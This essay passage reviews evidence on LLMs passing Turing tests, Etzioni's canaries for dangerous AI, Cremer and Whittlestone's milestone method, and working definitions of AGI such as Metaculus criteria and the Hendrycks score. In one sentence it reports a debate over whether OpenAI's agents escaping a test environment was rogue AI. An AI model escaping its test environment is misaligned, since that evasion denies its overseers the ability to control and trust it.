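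Some models got only a basic prompt saying they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also got a *persona prompt*, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human.

| System | Persona prompt? | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
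| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

Three systems reached 50%, but only with the persona prompt. Their results were much better than Goostman's, and the test had a harder format and a sensible pass mark.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but they would have picked it only half the time if they could not tell it from a person. So they did notice differences between the conversations, but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Dolan reports that they tended to take small spelling mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a human. The persona prompt encouraged GPT-4.5 to behave this way, while the real people had no such instructions. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*,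 say that a score above 50% shows that something went wrong with the experiment. That seems too strong, since Turing asked only how often the interrogator would decide wrongly.

### How much depends on the rules?

Rahimov and colleagues have other complaints about the three-party study. The median conversation had about eight messages, counting both sides. Nobody checked that participants had understood their role, and nobody paid them extra for a correct answer. Judges also got worse at detecting the AI over the eight rounds, although practice should have helped, and about a quarter of them failed to pick out ELIZA.

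To measure how much such details matter, they tested the same small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, under two sets of rules. In the simple version, the judge had one two-minute chat. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes with a human and an AI side by side, took a quiz on the instructions, and shared a bonus with the human witness for a correct verdict. Without a persona prompt, judges were right 68% of the time in the simple version and 93% in the enhanced one. With a persona prompt, they were right 44% and 71% of the time, so the same model would pass the simple test and fail the enhanced one. Each group had only 29 to 41 judges, and the model is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures don't carry over to GPT-5. The experiment also changed the time, format and incentives together, so it can't show which mattered most.

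Longer conversations are the most obvious way to make the test harder, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Who are you?* reports that in "Human or Not?", an online game with 1.5 million players and a two-minute limit, people who were talking to a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time. In a study by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, which Rahimov and colleagues summarise, interrogators had unlimited time and identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. But judges in Jones and Bergen's replication did no better with fifteen minutes than with five, and LLaMa scored 56% at both lengths. The model, the prompt or the judges may explain more of Temtsin's result than the extra time does.

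The judge's skill seems to matter more, if machines count as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could pick out the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party study, each with one human and one AI witness. The original human judges had been right in 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from its statistical patterns, was right in 89%. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge.

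The persona prompt also made the language models less accurate as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs without a persona and only 59% with one. GPTZero did about as well in both cases, so even the successful imitations left statistical traces that people didn't notice. Hager and colleagues warn that the best AI judges are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text by those witnesses.

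It is less clear whether expert humans would do better. In the three-party study, participants who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than the others. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online recruits, perhaps because they could ask about the campus. But knowing about language models is different from being practised at detecting them, and a test with judges chosen for that skill could come out differently. Turing himself said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines.

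The bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, has much tougher rules. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor $10,000, for charity, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor thinks it won't happen by then, partly because he believes human intelligence depends on having a body and a lifetime of experience in it.

Under their rules, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. In the main three-party study, judges had five minutes to split between two candidates. Two hours with each candidate gives a judge time to teach it something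 new, return to it an hour later and look for contradictions.

The bet is still open in late 2026. The short studies don't settle it in Kurzweil's favor. No machine has met the conditions, but this is weak evidence for Kapor, because a machine that could pass would still need a formal contest to prove it. Some people, including a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, would wait for a different test before saying that AI has passed.

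### Imitation or intelligence?

Hardly anyone treated the pass as the arrival of human-level AI, a muted reaction for a test that had been famous for 75 years. The pass "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. That slightly exaggerates, since the peer-reviewed version got some coverage, for example from Bradley (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*.

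One explanation is that the test measures imitation. Data from Jones and Bergen's 2024 study support this. Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 43% concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. The prompt instructed GPT-4 not to seem too knowledgeable, whereas Goostman's character had been an excuse for the program's ignorance. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that raw brainpower is no longer the issue.

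The gap between the two prompts supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 had the same general abilities when it scored 36% as when it scored 73%, so a few lines about slang and shyness made the difference between failing and passing. A defender of the test could reply that an intelligent player would have worked out for itself how to seem human, so the 36% was the fairer score. Bergen similarly says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

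The other explanation is that people ignored a real milestone. Scientific American describes the episode as one of many in which people raised the bar as soon as a machine cleared it, and cites Hofstadter's view that they do so to keep humans distinct. Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have said that learning and using language needs no intelligence. ELIZA's low scores are also evidence that judges won't believe just anything. Open conversation on any subject was far beyond every twentieth-century program, and it is hard to dismiss the ability as a trick merely because machines now have it.

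Some of the people who dismissed the result had not changed their minds, however. Minsky attacked practical contests in 1995, and Levesque had proposed his replacement by 2011, long before any machine passed. Anyone who had said in advance that the test would show human-level intelligence has more to explain. Jones and Bergen seem right that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, but is some evidence of it. A five-minute pass is rather weak evidence, because we now know that a persona prompt can produce one. It is much stronger evidence that people can no longer assume the stranger they are chatting with is human.

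Researchers have also tested how well AI imitates humans outside conversation. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including word association, image captioning and guessing where people look in a picture. They found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing.

### Should anyone run the test at all?

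Gonçalves argues that most criticism of the Turing test misses the point because it treats a thought experiment as a design for a contest. Turing changed the game's players and conditions several times in his paper, which would be careless in an experimental protocol but makes sense if each version answered a particular critic. In this reading, Turing used the game to show that a digital computer could in principle imitate any intellectual performance. McCarthy and Minsky took it as a statement of AI's goal and never thought of running it.

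Gonçalves adds that Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it. In 1951 Turing described rigging a machine's education as "a gross form of cheating". He wanted a machine's human fallibility to come from learning, without special coaching, and persona prompts look a lot like coaching.

But Turing's paper does not fit this reading perfectly. He wrote that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and in his sample dialogue the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong. He also gave his forecast a time limit and a percentage. He said the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes the experiment to mean building a learning machine. It seems more likely that Turing meant the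 game as both an argument and something people might one day try.

In January 2026 Ng proposed the *Turing-AGI Test*, which leaves the judge free to choose what to test, as Turing's did, but does not require the AI to pass as human. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs a work task lasting several days without revealing it beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

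Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He thinks companies have been claiming that AGI is close by quietly using a much lower bar, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to fund. He also dislikes benchmarks with fixed questions, because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge who can set any task avoids this problem and can test for breadth. He would be pleased if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype.

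Ng's proposal measures something more useful than whether a machine can pass for a shy student. But it has the same gap as Turing's test, because Ng does not say how many judges or tasks a system must face. A machine that matches a skilled call-centre operator has not shown that it can do every intellectual task, yet a company could pass with one well-chosen job and claim AGI, which is what Ng wants to stop. If the judges set enough varied tasks to prevent this, a pass would come too late to serve as a warning, which is Etzioni's objection to the full Turing test. As of late 2026, the test appears to remain a proposal.

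## What became of the canaries that experts proposed?

In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". (The full text appears, with a critic's objections, in *Response to Oren Etzioni*.) He was tired of speculation about superintelligence and wanted to identify the early signs that it was coming, so he named four canaries. A year later, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone published their method for finding canaries, with three candidates of their own.

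By late 2026 AI had passed one of Etzioni's canaries and parts of two others. It is much harder to say whether it has passed any of Cremer and Whittlestone's.

### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni deliberately left out games such as Go, poker and Quake. He argued that most of the so-called intelligence in a game-playing program is human work, because people frame the problem and design the solution. He credited AlphaGo's victory over human Go champions to the team at DeepMind, since the machine "merely ran the algorithm". He wrote that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish, digest it and regurgitate it for them.

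This argument leads to his first canary, a machine that frames its own problems, but it fits the others less well. People also frame the problem for a driverless car when they choose its sensors, label its training data and decide what counts as bad driving. Etzioni included driving because it requires life-critical decisions in real time among unpredictable people. That makes driving harder than Go, but a good engineering team might still solve it without building a more general machine.

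He also claimed that after a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and choose red lines before human-level AI emerged. His critics immediately disputed this.

The table gives a verdict on each canary by Etzioni's own criterion.

| Canary | Criterion | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Turing test | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Passed |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly passed |
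| AI doctors | Roughly a doctor's abilities, across many tasks and unexpected circumstances | Not passed |
| Formulating learning problems | A machine identifies, frames and shapes what it will learn | Partly passed |

**Dialogue.** Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He concluded that AI that couldn't work out what "it" meant was not close to taking over the world. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily and can discuss a novel or a tax problem for an hour. They probably passed this canary in 2022 or 2023. Nobody can give an exact date because Etzioni didn't say how substantive the dialogue or how rich the topic had to be.

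Etzioni described a much stricter Turing test in an October 2020 conversation, transcribed in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He would first give the program the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay questions, then move on to films and the weather. The program would also have to make the same mistakes people make. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics, so the exam would no longer stop a good model. But Etzioni meant the test to show whether human-level AI had arrived, and a high SAT score would only have got a program to the second stage.

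**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni thought companies should deploy self-driving cars in a limited way once they reduced accident rates, but that the canary would fall only when they could drive at a human level. He worried about atypical situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.

Cars have probably crossed the first threshold. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal, and American regulators require companies to report such crashes. The distance is too short to compare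 deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

The second threshold is handling whatever a competent human driver can, and the evidence for it is more mixed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The company explained that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that too many requests had come in at once. The taxis also keep to areas the company has prepared, whereas a licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar town.

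**AI doctors.** Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and handle surprises. He had already dismissed superhuman analysis of medical images as only a small part of the job.

AI has made the most progress on interviewing. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), Google researchers had actors play patients in 159 cases and consult both a chatbot called AMIE and a primary care doctor by text. Specialists who read the consultations rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. But the actors knew which symptoms they were supposed to have, and the doctors were not used to working by text chat.

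Untrained people are harder to interview. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group, partly because they left out important details that a good doctor would have asked about. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

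In a study of 39,849 real visits to clinics in Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI found that clinicians with an AI adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without one. But the clinicians still treated the patients. Etzioni's criterion requires breadth, and each of these studies tests only part of a doctor's job.

**Formulating learning problems.** In the Stanford conversation, Etzioni called this probably the most interesting of his canaries. He imagined a program that could decide what to learn, label the data and formulate the *loss function*, which measures how wrong a model's answers are during training.

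AI can now do much of the second and third jobs. Developers routinely use language models to label or grade training data, and in 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues used one to invent loss functions that worked about as well as human-designed ones. AI has made less progress at deciding what to learn. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its "AI Scientist" to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The system had come up with the hypotheses, run the experiments and written the papers, and reviewers scored one above the bar for acceptance. So a machine has framed a small learning problem of its own, though people chose the general subject and picked which three papers to submit.

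The best outside evidence about AI's role in a leading company's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

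These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, but this deserves little weight because experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower.

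Even a precise measurement of speed would not settle whether this canary has been passed. A researcher could decide what a model should learn, then have an AI write the code, run fifty variants and report the best. Research might go twice as fast while a person still did all the framing. Anthropic's researchers seem to work roughly this way, since METR found that people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

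*Response to Oren Etzioni* agreed with him that this canary is important. It guessed that AI would probably not do the task impressively within ten years, and that human-level AI would probably be very close once AI did. If both guesses are right, the partial pass is a more serious warning than a chatbot's conversation or a robot taxi's safety record.

### What Etzioni said later

OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after the article appeared. In the October 2020 conversation, Etzioni said that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He called the excitement "déjà vu all over again" and recalled that people had once expected human-level intelligence to follow soon after a program proved logical theorems. He said GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He said machines might still reach intelligence by another route, as a Boeing 747 flies without being much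 like a bird.

In an early 2026 interview, reported in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, Etzioni said, "We haven't achieved artificial reliability." An AI agent might save him an hour and a half on one request, then produce garbage in response to a nearly identical one. He also rejected the idea that AI was a new digital species and called agents "power tools, but still tools". That October, Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Etzioni on AI* about his debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose warnings about superintelligence he had criticised in 2020. They disagreed over whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

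Etzioni's 2020 article did not make reliability a condition for sounding the alarm, though his concern about it is reasonable and helps explain why a fluent chatbot is still a long way from an AI doctor. He wrote that Andrew Ng was "entirely correct" to compare worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, "until the canaries start dying". One of his canaries died around 2023, so by his published rule, Ng's comparison is no longer a reason to dismiss the worry, whether or not the worry is justified.

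### Cremer and Whittlestone's method

Etzioni chose his canaries himself and called the list illustrative. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a procedure that would give reasons for choosing one milestone over another. They complained that surveys record when experts expect an advance but cannot show why they disagree or what would change their minds.

Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. Experts name what AI still lacks, link the resulting milestones in a causal graph, and pick out those that unlock many others. For the first step, the two advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities they find missing in machines. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because nobody is an expert on that.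 For the second step, experts can each draw a graph, then debate to reach a shared one, and vote if they cannot agree.

The 25 interviews behind their trial run came from an earlier study by Cremer, with experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. In drawing the graph, the two of them thought, for example, that handling abstract concepts might be needed to account for things one cannot observe, which in turn matters for reasoning about causes. They acknowledge that the method's value lies in having a group of experts deliberate. The trial skipped that step, so the choice of canaries rests on the judgement of two people.

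### Can anyone tell whether AI has passed them?

*Variable binding* is the ability to keep track of which thing fills which role. For example, "Anna hired Ben" and "Ben hired Anna" contain the same words but swap the roles. A representation is *disentangled* if it stores separate features separately, so that a system can change an object's colour without changing its shape. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that these two abilities underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

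Language models now write grammatical prose and solve hard mathematical problems. If the arrows are right, the models presumably have some form of variable binding. But they might have learned to do these things without it, in which case the arrows are wrong. Finding out requires looking inside a model. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models sentences about where several people lived and found patterns in the models' internal activity that linked each person to a place. When they swapped these patterns, the models mixed up who lived where, which is good evidence of binding in simple cases.

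The evidence on disentanglement is harder to interpret. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which looks like entanglement, but researchers can often recover separate features from combinations of neurons. Cremer and Whittlestone did not say which would count, or how much binding is enough, so this canary can't be decided as it stands.

Flexible memory, which was supposed to make continual learning possible, is easier to judge. Today's AI agents have part of it, because they can save notes and consult them later, but a model does not usually update its underlying knowledge from new information. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Later that year he still shortened his forecast for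 AGI to two or three years. The fairest verdict is "partly passed". Of the three canaries, this is the one whose full pass would probably be obvious to users.

*Positing unobservables* means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Psychologists test something similar in children with false-belief tasks. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what someone who reads the label will think is inside. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. But Tomer Ullman had found that the earlier GPT-3.5 failed when he made small changes to the tasks. When he made the bag transparent, for instance, the model still said that the person would expect chocolate.

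Newer models may well get the transparent bag right, but that would not show whether they represent another person's belief or have learned from many stories how such passages usually continue. Cremer and Whittlestone also defined the ability in terms of visual scenes, and it is unclear whether reading about a bag counts. For these reasons, it is also impossible to decide whether this canary has been passed.

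### Visible results and hidden mechanisms

Outsiders can check most of Etzioni's canaries. Anyone can talk to a chatbot, and a city can count crashes. But they can learn little from a low crash rate about how a car's software works, or whether the same methods would help a machine do anything else. The three candidates from Cremer and Whittlestone's graph are harder to check. Variable binding, for example, would be a very informative milestone if it makes four other abilities possible, but it happens inside a network, where nobody can observe it directly.

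Etzioni's first canary falls between the two. It concerns how research gets done and should be visible in principle, but a few companies hold the evidence. Anthropic has set itself a related early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders have little chance of settling the question if the company and its evaluators can disagree about it after sharing private data.

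The arrows are even harder to check than the milestones, because they specify no date or amount. If models have variable binding but still lack flexible memory, Cremer and Whittlestone can say that flexible memory hasn't followed yet. They suggest that future graphs include timescales, which would make it possible to show that an arrow is wrong. They also say that we can learn how accurate the method is only by trying it and tracking its predictions.

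The method may work better on narrower questions. In their other example, on voter manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. They guessed that one answer might be that voters stop chatting when they notice they are talking to a bot. The Turing-test experiments suggest that this obstacle has largely disappeared, at least in short chats.

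People can also look for the harm. Etzioni, who founded a non-profit to detect faked media before the 2024 elections, told GeekWire that deepfakes had not significantly changed the results. That does not refute the warning about persuasive chatbots, which are different from deepfakes. He now worries that thousands of AI agents could flood congressional, school board and mayoral races with coordinated fakes. Election officials and researchers would know roughly what to look for in such a campaign.

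## What became of the working definitions of AGI?

Canary milestones are hard to judge as warnings without a way to tell when AGI has arrived. People have tried to define AGI as something they can check, such as a household chore, a set of four tests, a score out of 100 or a clause in a business contract. As of late 2026, most of these definitions are unmet or nobody has tested them properly. Yet in September the president of OpenAI said that AGI might already exist, without saying which definition he had in mind.

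### Coffee, college and work

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. His remark became a test in which a robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee, water, a mug and the machine, and work out how to use them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) traces the test to a 2010 item in *Fast Company*. It adds that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, later included the test in a list of five tasks and required a single system to complete three of them to count as AGI.

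In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes that were not in their training data. Later that year the company showed a robot making espresso on a professional machine it had practised on. Each demonstration covers roughly half of Wozniak's test, but nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated all of it. A system without a body cannot pass, so people who define AGI by mental abilities alone can ignore the result.

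Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested in 2012 that a robot should enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. No machine appears to have done this, though language models can already do much of the written work. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher marks than the real students. The exams were online and unsupervised, however, and a degree also involves seminars, group projects and remembering last year's courses.

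Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the *employment test* in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so the test is useful long before AI passes it.

The definition doesn't specify how good "acceptably" is or how much the machine may cost. Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) specifies these details for HLMI. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine at that cost limit could meet the definition but be too expensive to replace anyone.

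No one has run a test of this kind across whole occupations. Researchers usually test tasks taken from jobs, which is cheaper but leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, mentions an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is a single case, and many shops run by people also lose money.

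### Four tests for one system

Metaculus is a website where people forecast the dates of future events, so its questions need rules for deciding when an event has happened. In January 2020, a user asked when the first AGI would arrive. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* preserves the original rules, which require a "single unified software system" to meet four criteria. The site later changed "artificial general intelligence" in the title to "weakly general AI". AI has come close to meeting all four criteria, but with different systems and often under easier conditions.

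The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. That contest has ended, but language models have passed three-party Turing tests. This probably meets the requirement, although a strict referee might dispute whether they pass reliably.

It must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande. UNICORN reached that score, but only after training specifically on such questions. GPT-4, a much more general system, scored 87.5% in 2023. Developers have since largely stopped reporting scores on the test, though today's best models would very likely pass.

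The third criterion requires the system to reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, which was a score of 600 in 2016. GPT-4 scored 700, but the criterion also requires the system to work from images of the pages and to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The web contains far more than ten, so a developer would probably have to remove them from the training data.

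Finally, the system must learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI lab, mastered the game in 2018, but it needed billions of frames and relied on returning to saved positions. No general-purpose model seems to have publicly met this criterion.

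The system must be "unified", so no one can pass by bundling UNICORN with Go-Explore. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. A demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers can resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

No developer appears to have made such a statement. To make one, a company would have to train a model without SAT exams and have it play an old Atari game, and it has little commercial reason to do either. The question could therefore stay open even after AI has every ability on the list.

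Doubts of this sort may help to explain why forecasts for weakly general AI moved later even as AI improved greatly. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median date of April 2027. Two months later the estimate was October 2027, and by July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028, sixteen months later than the first estimate.

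### Levels instead of a finish line

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. The grid classifies systems by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by performance, which has six levels.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which classifies systems by performance and generality. Level 0 is no AI, Levels 1 to 4 are "emerging", "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", and Level 5 is "superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso reaches the 99th. Deep Blue is classed as a virtuoso, but a narrow one. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical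 tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues based the scheme on nine earlier definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they judged a system by what it can do, regardless of method, and did not require consciousness. They also did not require deployment, since laws or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use. A driverless car that could drive anywhere would get credit for that ability even in a country that banned it.

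They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI", roughly at the level of an unskilled person or slightly better. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the 2025 update still put AI at that level, below "competent AGI". They don't seem to have published a rating for Astra.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement because the scheme has no fixed list of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel found "narrow or general" too crude and proposed five levels of generality. The grid might label a system "general" whether it can do thirty kinds of office work or nearly all of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Morris and colleagues were willing to change the definition if researchers learned to measure a system's internal processes.

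DeepMind researchers have since proposed replacing some of this judgement with measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers would give private tests of each faculty to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperformed on each faculty.

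If a system beat the median person on all ten faculties, that would suggest it could do well in many real situations. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail some tasks that most people can do. But the three profiles in their paper are hypothetical, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties. Huxiu reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps.

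### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores real models against that definition. To make the definition measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

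Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for working out hidden rules, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10, losing 2 points on hidden rules and 1 on adapting to feedback. The "AGI Score" is the sum of the ten totals.

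| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 22 of them in the three kinds of memory. It scored zero for storage, meaning it could not reliably learn something on Monday and use it on Friday. It lost points for retrieval because it often made things up. It also lost 7 points for speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly.

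The definition includes example questions for each ability, but no fixed test that a computer can mark. Anyone can give a system the tasks and publish a score, and others can judge whether the grading seems fair. The lack of a fixed test makes it harder for developers to train for the exact questions, but two graders may well disagree. The 58% total for GPT-5 that some later papers quote comes from an earlier version of the paper.

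The biggest disagreement might be about memory. A chatbot can save notes about a user and read them the next day, or keep a very long conversation in view. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and outside search tools "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that a model's apparent intelligence would then depend on its harness. A grader following Burnell and colleagues might give points for saved notes where Hendrycks and colleagues would give none.

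In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would score 100% within a year. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that ordinary research and engineering could close most of the gaps. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's colleagues, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

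There seems to have been no official rescoring. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses their published scores to represent a frontier model. In the spring, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. The 57% score is now more than a year old and is little evidence of how the best current systems would do.

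### A definition with money attached

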